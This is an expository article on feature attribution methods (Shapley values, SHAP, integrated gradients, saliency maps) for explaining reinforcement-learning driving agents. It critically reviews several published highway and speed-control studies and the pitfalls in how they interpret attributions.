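The shares add up because, in any order, adding the n inputs one at a time moves the output from v(no inputs) to v(all inputs), and each step is credited to the input just added. The steps have the same total in every order, so their averages also add up to that total. Shapley proved that no other method does this while also giving equal shares to interchangeable inputs, giving nothing to an input that never changes v(S), and adding the shares for two outputs when the outputs are added. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the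 result with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote and no party can do so alone, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

A neural network can't compute v(S) directly, because it needs a number for every input. SHAP, a family of estimation methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, typically replaces the missing inputs with values from recorded data and averages the resulting outputs. The reference is then the average action in those data. For the car-following policy with independent inputs, each input's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

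Over the whole recording, the shares of the two inputs vary equally, which is why both inputs had a correlation of 0.71 with the acceleration. But the average share of each input is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that this always happens when the data come from the policy's own driving and the calculation conditions on the known inputs. Plots that rank inputs over many decisions therefore have to average the absolute values of the shares.

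### Integrated gradients

Another method starts from the gradient, which is the change in the output per unit of change in each input. For a small enough step, the change in the output is the sum of each input's gradient times its step. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, apply this along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, and collect the terms that belong to each input:

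IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the line. Since the small steps cover the whole distance, the shares add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the car-following example the gradients are 0.2 and 0.5 everywhere, so the shares are −5 × 0.2 and −2 × 0.5, again −1 m/s² each.

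Averaging the gradient matters when the output levels off. Suppose a policy's acceleration equals its input x, capped at 1 m/s², and x is 2. The gradient there is 0, so a method that used only the local gradient would give x no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 raised the acceleration from 0 to 1 m/s². Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives x credit for the full 1 m/s².

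Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), g is always the smaller number in min(g, s), so only g has a non-zero gradient. Integrated gradients therefore gives g, the binding limit, the whole 1 m/s². Shapley values give g and s 0.5 m/s² each, because both had to rise for the minimum to rise. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

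The method is more practical for images because it needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while going through the pixels of a 100 by 100 image one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs of the network.

The 2017 paper also argued that integrating along some path is the only way to satisfy a few reasonable requirements, including that the shares add up. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a counterexample to the version of this claim limited to paths that never double back. For the function x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), a path that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1) meets every requirement and gives shares of 1 and −1. These shares add up correctly, but it is strange that the second input receives −1 when its value is the same at both ends of the path.

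With real models, the choice of method often changes the ranking of the inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend that studies reporting shares always state the baseline and how they handled missing inputs.

### An input that the policy doesn't use

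Now add the lead vehicle's brake light to the observation. The policy's formula stays the same, so the light has no effect on the acceleration. For simplicity, suppose the relative speed is always either −2 or 2 m/s, equally often, and the light is on exactly when it is −2. The gap error averages zero and is independent of both. At the moment to be explained, the gap error is −5 m, the relative speed is −2 m/s and the light is on.

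One way to compute v(S) is to replace the missing inputs with values drawn from the recording, independently of the known ones. If only the light is known, the relative speed is still equally likely to be −2 or 2, and the expected acceleration stays at 0. Revealing the light never changes the result, so the light's share is zero.

The alternative is to condition on the known inputs by averaging only over recorded moments that match them. Knowing that the light is on then implies a relative speed of −2 m/s, which makes the expected acceleration −1 m/s². The light and the relative speed each come before the other in half of the orders. Whichever comes first receives the full −1 m/s², and the other receives zero.

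| Input | Independent replacement (m/s²) | Conditioning (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap error | −1 | −1 |
| Relative speed | −1 | −0.5 |
| Brake light | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | −2 | −2 |

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If a lit brake light came with a relative speed of −2 m/s only 90% of the time, the light's share would be −0.4 m/s² and the relative speed's share would be −0.6 m/s². The two ways of computing v(S) are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are independent, and traffic inputs rarely are.

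In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use a similar example to argue for independent replacement. They distinguish the real properties of an object from the numbers fed to the algorithm. On the road, braking causes both the light and the change in relative speed. Inside the computer, the numbers are separate causes of the output, and changing one doesn't change the others. To find the effect of setting some inputs, the calculation should therefore draw the rest from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the inputs that were set. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditioning and used independent replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was the right quantity and that attempts to improve it were a mistake.

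The main objection to independent replacement is that it produces impossible inputs. In the example, the policy has to respond to a lead vehicle that is pulling away with its brake light on, which never occurs in the recording. This is not a problem for a linear formula, but a neural network may output almost anything for a combination that was absent from its training data. The problem is worse with highway-env's default observation, where a row of five zeros means that there is no vehicle. If a calculation sets only the relative position to zero and leaves "presence" at 1, the row describes a car in the same place as the ego vehicle.

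Beechey and colleagues prefer conditioning for this reason. They also doubt that guaranteeing unused inputs zero credit is worth much, because trained networks tend to use every input a little. Others find it informative to credit an unused input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate in which one side wants attributions to include an unused input's indirect influence and the other finds this paradoxical.

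But conditioning requires a model of how the inputs depend on each other, which is hard to build for continuous inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that one common shortcut trains a second network to approximate the conditional averages, so the shares no longer describe the original function. For a driving policy, the averages also depend on the traffic and on the policy's own earlier actions. If the lead vehicle's brake light broke and came on at random, the light's conditional share would vanish without any change to the policy.

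*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends independent replacement for explaining the model and conditioning for exploring relationships in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes independent replacement as much simpler to estimate and more useful for debugging, because it can distinguish between two correlated inputs when the model uses only one. Independent replacement is therefore the better default for finding out what a driving policy responds to, provided that the analyst checks how unrealistic the replacements are.

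In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts found clearest draws every missing input separately. But this breaks even more of the links between inputs and makes impossible combinations more common, so people's preferences don't settle the matter.

### SHAP on a speed-control agent

Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) presented an early application to driving in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*. Their agent controls only the speed of a car, on a single-lane route with randomly placed speed limits. They trained it with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose actor outputs one definite action. The action ranges from −1 (maximum braking) to 1 (maximum acceleration). The reward penalizes slow driving, speeding, energy use and abrupt changes in acceleration.

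The agent has seven inputs: its speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, and the values and distances of the next two limits within 150 m. After training, Liessner and colleagues recorded a drive along a test route and computed approximate SHAP values from the actor network and the recorded states. They avoided random test inputs because these might include combinations the agent had never encountered. However, SHAP recombines recorded values, so the calculation can still produce such combinations.

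They work through one decision, made 270 m into the route, shortly after the speed limit rose to 33.3 m/s. The contribution in the last row of inputs below was calculated by subtraction.

| Input | Value | Contribution to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (base rate) | | 0.08 |
| Speed | 21.7 m/s | −0.78 |
| Previous acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | 0.09 |
| Current speed limit | 33.3 m/s | 1.45 |
| Next two limits and their distances | 33.3 m/s and 150 m, for both | about 0.16 together |
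| Sum | | 1.0 |

Liessner and colleagues conclude that the agent accelerates fully mainly because the speed limit is high. The action is already at its maximum, so a slightly higher limit couldn't raise it. The 1.45 therefore doesn't measure how sensitive the action is to the limit at this moment.

To show a whole drive, Liessner and colleagues stacked nine plots over the distance travelled: the speed with its limit, the action, and each of the seven inputs. Each input's curve is red where the input raised the action, blue where it lowered it and grey where it had little effect. Low speeds raised the action and high speeds lowered it, as expected of an agent that holds a target speed. The distance to the next limit lowered the action at around 300 m, where a lower limit was coming up. The previous acceleration pushed the action in its own direction, which they attribute to the penalty on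 abrupt changes.

The curves for the second upcoming limit were mostly grey, and the study infers that this information seems less important to the agent. But the test route never had two changes of limit within 150 m, so the distance to the second limit was recorded as 150 m throughout. Replacing one recorded distance with another therefore changed nothing, and the distance's share had to be zero whatever the policy had learned. The value of the second limit was always a copy of the first. Testing the claim would have required a route with closely spaced limits.

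The other findings are plausible, but plausibility was also the study's standard for judging them, and they come from one agent on one route. Later highway studies have applied SHAP to agents that must deal with other vehicles.

### Dividing the action, the result or the prediction

An image classifier has one obvious output to explain, but with reinforcement learning an analyst can divide the action, the reward that actually follows, or the network's prediction of that reward among the inputs. Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL, covers all three, and they use a small example to show that the answers differ.

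A car navigates by road signs that give a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but the routes to the left and right are equally long. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point per move and gains 10 on arrival, so its expected score is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The table gives the shares assigned to the sign's direction and distance, computed with conditioning.

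| What the shares divide | First junction: direction, distance | Second junction: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Actual expected reward | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Predicted reward | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The car turns right at one junction and left at the other, so the reference probability of each turn is 0.5. Knowing the sign raises the probability of the chosen turn to 1, and the two inputs share that increase equally. As in the brake-light problem, the distance receives half the credit even if the car follows only the arrow, because either number identifies the junction in this small example.

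For the actual reward, the calculation withholds inputs only at the junction being analyzed and lets the car drive normally elsewhere. At the first junction, a random turn leads to 8 points anyway, so the sign contributes nothing. At the second, a random turn earns 9 or −1 points, an average of 4, so the sign contributes the remaining 5 of the 9 points. For the prediction, the reference is the average of 8 and 9. Both inputs lower the estimate at the first junction because they show that the goal is still far away.

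Several earlier studies applied SHAP to the value function. Beechey and colleagues point out that this explains a prediction, and that it is a mistake to read the results as reasons for behavior. In their tic-tac-toe example, both players play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw. Because the predicted result never changes, every square's share of it is zero, even when the agent must block a specific square to avoid losing. In driving, the risk of this mistake is greatest with a DQN, because its only outputs are values. As with correlations, the remedy is to use the difference between two manoeuvres' values.

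### The cost of an exact answer

The Shapley formula uses v(S) for every set of inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each additional input. Liessner's seven inputs form 128 sets, and the 25 inputs of highway-env's default observation form about 33.6 million. With conditioning, each v(S) is an average over all matching states.

Analysts can reduce the computation by sampling some of the orders or by grouping inputs. If the five numbers that describe each vehicle enter and leave together, there are only five players and 32 sets. Grouping also prevents half-deleted vehicles, such as a car with a presence of 1 and no position, but the result no longer shows whether a car's distance or its speed mattered.

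Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks to estimate each input's share. The first learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from observations with some inputs masked. Many different states look the same once masked, so the network's best prediction is the average of the policy's probabilities over those states, which is exactly v(S) with conditioning. The second network learns to output the shares of all inputs at once, and a final correction spreads any remaining error evenly across them so that they add up to the correct total.

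In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight inputs and 53 states, the networks' estimates had a mean squared error below 0.01 when compared with the exact shares. In versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training settled after roughly a million updates for each network. Nobody can compute the exact shares at that size, and stable training alone doesn't show that the estimates are right. A variant that replaces the first network with single sampled states halved the training time in the small game.

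These experiments all used games and grid worlds with discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek say continuous states are a major difficulty because recordings cover them only sparsely. A driving log may contain no two moments with exactly the same gap and speed, so averaging would require an additional model of the traffic.

### Saliency maps

For policies that take images as inputs, the most common attribution is a saliency map, a picture in which brightness shows how strongly each pixel affects an output. The simplest kind uses the absolute value of the gradient, which measures sensitivity rather than a share of the action. For the car-following policy, this value is 0.2 for the gap error and 0.5 for the relative speed in every situation, even when both inputs are zero.

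Gradients also depend on units. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) ranked the inputs of a controller for industrial compressors by averaging absolute gradients over many states. They also used SHAP and deliberate input changes. For the car-following policy, the average gradient would be 2.5 times as large for relative speed as for gap error, although the two inputs contribute equally in the recorded traffic. Multiplying each gradient by the input's standard deviation corrects this.

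In *Carl-Lead*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021) drew gradient maps for a driving agent trained with a variant of DQN in CARLA. The agent chooses a target speed of 0, 10, 20 or 30 km/h from three successive images that combine laser-scanner (lidar) data with a map, about half a million numbers. During one left turn across traffic, the bright areas were around nearby vehicles while the agent drove slowly, then spread along the route ahead as it accelerated. Cai and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent attends to its surroundings sensibly. However, they used the gradient of the highest estimated value, so the maps show what would change the predicted reward, which may differ from what would change the chosen speed. The maps also show only the gradient's absolute value, so they don't show whether a vehicle raised or lowered the estimate.

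A map can look sensible without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, either all together or layer by layer, and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing anything about the training. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, turned out to be independent of the weights. Cai and colleagues report no such test. The test is feasible for reinforcement learning, since *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) ran it on four game-playing DQN agents, with 1,000 states per game.

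The outcome of the test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks because its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. With a single car on an empty road, even a random network might produce a map with a bright car, because there is little else to highlight. Traffic scenes with several vehicles, only some of which matter to the decision, are a harder test. Passing it shows that the map depends on the weights, but an analyst still has to move or remove a highlighted car to find out whether it affects the action.

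## What have these analyses found in simulated driving?

Attribution explains one action at a time, and an hour of driving contains thousands of actions. To describe a whole policy, researchers have calculated attributions for many recorded decisions and studied them with the same averages, correlations and plots that work for raw inputs. Three such analyses, published since 2022, found two programming errors and a weakness in how one agent finishes its drives. They also found many patterns in the attributions, such as which inputs had the largest shares. These patterns are harder to interpret than the errors, because a large share can come from the choice of baseline or from the traffic as well as from the policy.

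### Two highway agents at Aptiv

Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk (2022), in *Attributation analysis of reinforcement learning-based highway driver*, examined two agents that their team built at the automotive company Aptiv. The manoeuvre agent chooses among six options: follow the lane, prepare to change left or right, change left or right, or abort. The second agent sets the acceleration while the car follows its lane. The team trained both with PPO on a simulated highway where the number of lanes, the traffic density and the behaviour of other drivers varied at random.

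The manoeuvre agent has 372 inputs and the acceleration agent 162, according to the September 2022 preprint by Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk. These inputs describe the car itself, the vehicles around it and the road. A hand-written safety rule also blocks manoeuvres that it classes as unsafe, so some of the variation in the manoeuvre probabilities comes from this rule. If an analyst finds that "change left" becomes unlikely when there is a car alongside, the cause may be the rule rather than anything the agent learned.

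Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk recorded 5 hours of driving by the manoeuvre agent and 3.5 hours by the acceleration agent, about 240,000 steps in all, and kept every tenth step. In their replies to reviewers, they say that this ensures the samples are independent. But the samples are only about 1.3 s apart, and a lane change usually takes longer than that, so one lane change can supply several samples. If an input and an attribution both retain 85% of their deviation from the average from one sample to the next, the manoeuvre agent's roughly 14,000 samples are worth about 2,300 independent ones. That is still plenty of data, though chance alone would often produce correlations of up to ±0.04.

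The attributions come from integrated gradients, with a baseline of an empty three-lane highway where the car drives at the maximum legal speed without accelerating. All the shares are therefore relative to the network's output on the empty road.

The straight path from an empty road to a busy one passes through unrealistic scenes. Suppose the busy road has a car 60 m ahead. If the code represents a missing vehicle by a row of zeros, as highway-env does, then a tenth of the way along the path, the network receives a car 6 m ahead with a tenth of its real length and width. The shares for other vehicles would include the network's response to such inputs.

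For each kind of input, Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk summed the attributions of all the surrounding vehicles, so "position of other vehicles" is one total. They then used t-tests to find the inputs whose mean attribution was significantly above 0.03. Because these tests were one-sided, an input that lowered a manoeuvre's probability by 0.2 on average would fail if the attributions kept their signs. For the inputs that passed, they compared manoeuvres using Welch's ANOVA, which allows the groups to have different variances. Finally, they computed Pearson and Spearman correlations, calling values below 0.4 weak and values above 0.8 strong.

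Most of these correlations relate an input's attribution either to the value of some input or to the agent's output (a manoeuvre probability or an acceleration), so they don't directly relate inputs to actions. The exception is mutual information, which Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk added at a reviewer's suggestion. For the acceleration agent, they calculated it between the action and both the values of the car's own inputs and the attributions. Pankiewicz's doctoral thesis, *Prediction model of an autonomous vehicle’s behavior, based on Artificial Intelligence methods* (2023), also contains scatterplots of the target acceleration against raw inputs, including the car's current acceleration and its previous action.

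### A large share can mean a large deviation

In box plots, one of the clearest patterns was that the car's distance from the lane centre had much larger shares for manoeuvres connected with a lane change than for following the lane or aborting. For following the lane and aborting, any share above zero was an outlier. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk say this matches a driver's intuition and proves that the network works as intended, at least in this respect.

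The same plot could appear if the network always responded to the distance in the same way. If an input has a constant weight w, the gradient is w everywhere on the path, so integrated gradients gives

attribution = w × (value − baseline value)

Suppose w is 0.4 per metre and the baseline is the lane centre. This input's share is 0.02 when the car is following its lane 0.05 m off centre, and 0.6 when the car is 1.5 m off centre in the middle of a lane change. The second share is 30 times as large only because the car is 30 times as far from the centre.

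The plot shows that the output depends on the input, since all the shares would be zero if w were zero. To check whether the input matters more during lane changes, an analyst could divide each share by the input's deviation from its baseline value. This gives the average gradient along the path, which is 0.4 in both cases here. The division becomes unreliable very close to the baseline, where the share and the deviation are both near zero.

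The formula causes a bigger problem for correlations, which don't reflect the size of a constant weight. Subtracting a constant from a variable and multiplying the result by another constant doesn't change Pearson's or Spearman's coefficient, except that a negative multiplier reverses its sign. So if an input has a constant weight, its correlation with its own attribution is exactly 1 or −1, whether the weight is 10 or 0.001.

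Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk nevertheless interpret correlations of this kind as changes in attention. They report that, when the manoeuvre agent evaluates following its lane, it attends less to the car's speed as the speed rises and more to the speed relative to the speed limit. They compare this to human drivers, who in their view stop thinking about absolute speed as they speed up and start comparing it with the limit.

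A policy with constant weights can produce the same pattern. Suppose the speed limit is 30 m/s, and the probability of following the lane contains the terms −0.01 × speed and 0.6 × (speed / limit). In the baseline, the car drives at the limit.

| Speed | Share of speed | Share of speed relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 25 m/s | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 30 m/s | 0 | 0 |

As the car accelerates, the share of speed falls and the share of relative speed rises, but the two weights are the same in every row of the table. The changing shares therefore don't show that the agent attends less to its absolute speed and more to the limit. Both shares are zero at 30 m/s only because that is the baseline.

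The formula in the preprint gives signed shares, but the attribution axes on its box plot and on its plots for the acceleration agent start at zero, so Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk may have used absolute values. That would not remove the problem, because the absolute values of both shares in the table would shrink to zero as the car approached the limit, even though the policy is just as sensitive to speed at 30 m/s as at 20 m/s. Liessner and colleagues more cautiously described their agent's SHAP values only as effects on the action.

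The reported pattern is also very weak. In Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk's tables, the speed-limit input's attribution for "follow lane" correlates with the car's speed at 0.024 (Pearson) and 0.065 (Spearman). The Pearson correlation is within the range of chance estimated above, and the Spearman correlation accounts for only 0.4% of the variation in the ranks.

The same tables contain much stronger correlations for lane changes. For a change to the left, the attribution of the speed-limit input has a Pearson correlation of −0.86 with the car's sideways position, −0.92 with its sideways speed and −0.89 with its angle to the lane. Constant weights would explain these correlations only if the car's speed relative to the limit varied closely with its sideways movement, which seems unlikely.

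They may instead arise because a probability can't exceed 1. If the sideways movement has already made "change left" almost certain, the speed-limit input can raise its probability only slightly. The three coefficients are also close to a single finding, since a car that is changing lanes is off centre, moving sideways and turned at the same time.

### Expectations from the people who built the agents

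For the acceleration agent, the attribution of the car's current acceleration had a moderate correlation with the agent's chosen acceleration. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk take this to mean that the agent pays more attention to acceleration as it increases. We would expect a positive correlation from arithmetic alone, because the attributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the action and the baseline action. In the known car-following rule, the gap error's attribution is 0.2 × gap error, so its correlation with the acceleration is 0.71, the same as that of the gap error itself.

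The correlation also doesn't show how small the shares can be. In Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk's plots, the share of the current acceleration reaches only about 0.014, while the combined share of other vehicles' positions reaches about 0.5. They write that the acceleration's share should be higher. The plots also show at least three separate patterns, which they attribute to factors outside the analysis. Coloring the dots by a third input, such as whether a car is directly ahead, would be a simple way to look for those factors.

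The positions of other vehicles had slightly larger shares when the agent was braking. An agent that brakes for traffic should show this pattern relative to an empty road, so the result is a reasonable check that this one does. It doesn't show that the agent braked because of the car in front, since the total includes every vehicle around the agent's car. Shares with opposite signs could also cancel in the total.

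Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk found a weak correlation between the attribution of other vehicles' positions and the car's speed, and for lane changes the correlation was negative. They had expected a strong correlation because they assumed that a driver compares their own speed with the distance to the vehicle ahead. But an agent can compare two quantities properly without such a correlation. The known car-following rule, for example, weighs the gap against the relative speed at every step, yet the gap error's share is uncorrelated with the relative speed if the inputs are independent.

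The expected patterns came from five experts. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk told reviewers that these experts were the Aptiv research team, including themselves, that had spent four years developing the agents. Because the team designed the inputs and the reward, agreement with its expectations is weaker evidence than agreement with those of independent drivers would be. The researchers had considered recording drivers' eye movements but decided against it because of a neighboring team's experience.

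It's also unclear what it would prove if an agent scored well but the analysis contradicted expectations. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk suggest that either the score is badly defined or the network has found a correct relation that people don't notice. The car-following example adds a third possibility, that people were wrong about what the measure would show, not about driving.

### Two errors that the plots exposed

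The most useful findings of the Aptiv study were two software errors. The first showed up in a scatterplot of attributions against input values. The car's sideways position should have been scaled to between −1 and 1, but the plotted values lay between −2 and 0. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk traced the error to the function that scales the observations and corrected it.

A correlation coefficient would not have revealed this error, because the faulty values are the correct ones minus 1, and subtracting a constant changes neither Pearson's nor Spearman's coefficient. A scatterplot shows the actual values on its axes, so anyone who knows the intended range can see the error. A histogram of each input would also show it, without any attributions.

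The second error was in the network's code. One group of inputs had no attribution in any sample because the code joined parts of the network incorrectly, so gradients didn't reach those inputs. The agent therefore couldn't use part of its observation, and its performance improved after the correction.

Raw correlations could easily have failed to reveal this. An input that is cut off from the output can still correlate with the action if it varies with inputs that are connected, like the unused brake light in the car-following example. With integrated gradients, its share is zero in every sample. An input that never leaves its baseline value also has a share of zero, so that harmless explanation has to be ruled out first. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk add that there are better methods for finding and fixing gradient problems, but the finding did not depend on assumptions about how a good driver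 thinks.

### A highway agent with an attention layer

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations* (Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a DQN agent in highway-env. Lazzaroni's doctoral thesis, *The Facets of Edge AI in Automotive* (2024), describes the same work in more detail. The agent drives on a three-lane highway with 15 other vehicles and makes one decision per second for up to 80 seconds. Its observation has one row of seven inputs for each of eight vehicles, starting with its own and followed by the others in order of distance. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 for speed and a penalty of 2 for a collision. After training, the agent completed 89% of its episodes and drove 2.3 km on average.

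Its network first encodes each vehicle separately. An attention layer then gives each vehicle a weight, with all weights adding up to 1, and uses these weights to combine the encoded vehicles. The later layers turn the result into an estimated value for each of the five manoeuvres. Bellotti and colleagues compared the attention weights with SHAP values, which they calculated for the estimated value of the chosen manoeuvre. The reference data came from 20 episodes, or 1,600 steps. SHAP gives a value to each input rather than each vehicle, so they scored each vehicle by the highest SHAP value among its seven inputs.

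*Designing an Interpretability Analysis Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL) Agents* (Bellotti, Lazzaroni et al., 2023) describes three views of the results. The episode view plots the manoeuvres, the lane and the highest-scoring vehicles along a timeline. The frame view shows one time step as a table of input values, with colours showing the SHAP values and attention weights. The aggregated view combines many episodes into statistics and heat maps of the road.

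In one episode, the closest or second-closest vehicle usually had the highest attention weight, which shifted to the next vehicle around the time the agent drew level. The highest SHAP value tended to shift to a vehicle further ahead before the agent began overtaking. The agent's own row had the highest SHAP value at only two steps, both while it was overtaking in the left lane, and its lane position was the important input at those steps.

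The frame view helps explain such jumps. At step 39 of this episode, the closest vehicle had the highest attention weight and the second-closest had the highest SHAP value. One second later, the second-closest vehicle ranked highest on both. The agent chose "faster" at both steps, although it was already driving at its maximum speed.

For the aggregated view, Lazzaroni used 150 test episodes and left out the unsuccessful ones, so the statistics describe how the agent drives when it doesn't crash. The longitudinal distance of a vehicle was the most important input in 76% of cases, the sideways position in 15% and a vehicle's heading in 9%. The second-closest vehicle most often had the highest SHAP value. Attention and SHAP selected the same vehicle in only 27% of cases, and the vehicles they selected were in different places:

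| | Vehicle with the highest attention weight | Vehicle with the highest SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 31.8 m | 47.9 m |
| Standard deviation of the distance | 15.2 m | 25.0 m |
| In the same lane as the agent | 61% | 46% |

The heat maps divide the road around the agent into cells 5 m long and one lane wide. One version counts how often the vehicle in each cell ranked first. Cells that are often occupied get high counts for that reason alone, so a second version divides each count by the amount of traffic in the cell. In this version, attention was consistently highest on whichever vehicle was in the three or four cells directly ahead, while the vehicles with the highest SHAP values were further away and more spread out across the lanes.

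Bellotti and colleagues conclude that attention covers the area near the agent while the decision takes in a wider horizon, which they call a valuable ability to anticipate. The difference in distance is large, but part of it may come from how they scored the vehicles. According to the formula Lazzaroni gives, a vehicle's score is its highest signed SHAP value. If the closest car's distance lowers the estimated value by 5 and a more distant car's position raises it by 1, the distant car gets the higher score even though its effect is a fifth as large. Close vehicles are the most likely to lower the estimate, because they threaten a collision or force the agent to slow down. Attention weights are never negative, so they don't have this bias. The code is open source, and repeating the comparison with absolute values would show how much of the difference remains.

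The shares also divide up a predicted reward rather than the choice between manoeuvres, which is the mistake Beechey and colleagues warn about. Lazzaroni uses the sum of the SHAP values as a sign of the agent's expected benefit, and notes that it jumps after a successful lane change. Between steps 39 and 40, the sum fell from 13.0 to 11.3 although the choice stayed the same.

Many of the choices also had no effect on the car. The simulator ignores a request to go faster at the maximum speed, or to move right from the rightmost lane. Lazzaroni gives the shares of the manoeuvres that the network chose and those that the car carried out:

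| Manoeuvre | Chosen | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 60% | 6% |
| Change right | 21% | 9% |
| Change left | 10% | 9% |
| Slower | 7% | 6% |
| Do nothing | 2% | 70% |

Most choices of "faster" therefore had no effect. Statistics over all steps mainly describe a car already at full speed, so a different vehicle could matter most when the car changes lanes. Separate statistics for the steps when the car changed lanes or braked would be more informative about those decisions.

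Speed rarely emerged as an important input. Lazzaroni attributes this to how little it varied, since the agent usually drove at 30 m/s and the other vehicles at around 22 m/s. Similarly, in the study by Liessner and colleagues, the second upcoming speed limit could not receive a share of the importance because it was constant. Lazzaroni's result doesn't show how the agent would respond to an unusually slow car.

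### What went wrong at the end of an episode

The three views were most useful together when the agent started to behave oddly. The timeline showed that the agent kept to its maximum speed until the last few seconds of the episode, when it alternated between slowing down and speeding up. It also showed that the most important input had changed to a vehicle's heading.

This was strange because, in the frames for steps 73 to 75, the headings with the highest SHAP values belonged to vehicles that weren't there. The agent was in the middle lane with no vehicle ahead of it in that lane, and only two others remained in view, one in each neighboring lane. It could have driven straight on between them, but it chose "slower" at steps 73 and 75 and ended the episode below its maximum speed.

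Those inputs can still carry information. The cosine of the heading is 0 in an empty row but 1 for a car driving straight ahead, so the network can use the heading as a second sign that a row is empty. Lazzaroni points out that the agent seldom overtakes all 15 vehicles, so it met few scenes like this during training. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that the agent can't overtake the last two vehicles because it has no reference vehicle further ahead.

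This explanation fits the SHAP values, but they can look similar even if the headings didn't cause the braking. SHAP measures departures from the reference data, where empty rows are probably rare, so a scene with several empty rows can produce large shares for the headings if the network gives them any weight at all. The agent may also have slowed down because there was a car close by on each side. Placing a vehicle far ahead in one of the empty rows would help to separate these explanations, since the agent should stop slowing down if it did so only because it lacked a reference.

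Similar behavior occurred at the end of other episodes, so the weakness doesn't seem to be due to chance. An overall success rate wouldn't show this weakness, because the agent completed these episodes without a collision.

### An agent at an intersection

An independent researcher's project from early 2025 examined a similar agent, a DQN with an attention layer, at a busy intersection in highway-env. The agent could only slow down, keep its speed or speed up. Its scores in ten test episodes ranged from −1.0 to 9.6. The only negative reward was −5 for a collision, so the two episodes with negative scores must each have included a collision.

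The project compared the trained network with an untrained one. Integrated gradients, averaged over 30 episodes, identified the presence of vehicles, their positions and one of the heading inputs as important for the final choice. Training had also produced visible patterns in the attention layer's weights. The researcher combined the layer's four attention heads, which each weigh the vehicles separately, into one matrix for this step, so the patterns can't be assigned to a particular head.

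The comparison with an untrained network is a useful control because it shows that the patterns came from training. The researcher also described how the agent might reach a decision, but labelled this part as speculative. One suggestion, marked as unverified, was that the attention layer calculates something like the distance between vehicles. The researcher also described the network's successive layers as sensory, processing and motor layers. This description would need more specific evidence, because any network of this type receives inputs at one end and produces actions at the other.

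### How far the results can be compared

All three analyses found that the positions of other vehicles were important, but they measured importance against different references. The Aptiv study used an empty road, while the study by Bellotti and colleagues used a reference drawn from the same recorded traffic. If a car were always exactly 30 m ahead, its position could have a large share in every decision when compared with an empty road, but it would have a share of zero when compared with the recorded traffic, because it would never differ from the reference. The first study also analysed manoeuvre probabilities and accelerations, whereas the other two analysed estimated values.

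It is also unclear whether the patterns come from the driving task or from one particular network. Lazzaroni's agent spent 45% of its time in the right lane and 28% in each of the others, although it received no reward for keeping right. Lazzaroni suggests that training settles on one of the outer lanes by chance, and reports cases of a preference for the left lane. An analysis of an agent that prefers the left lane might give different shares to lane position and to vehicles on either side, even with the same reward and simulator. Training several agents from different random starting weights and repeating the analysis on each would show which patterns are stable.

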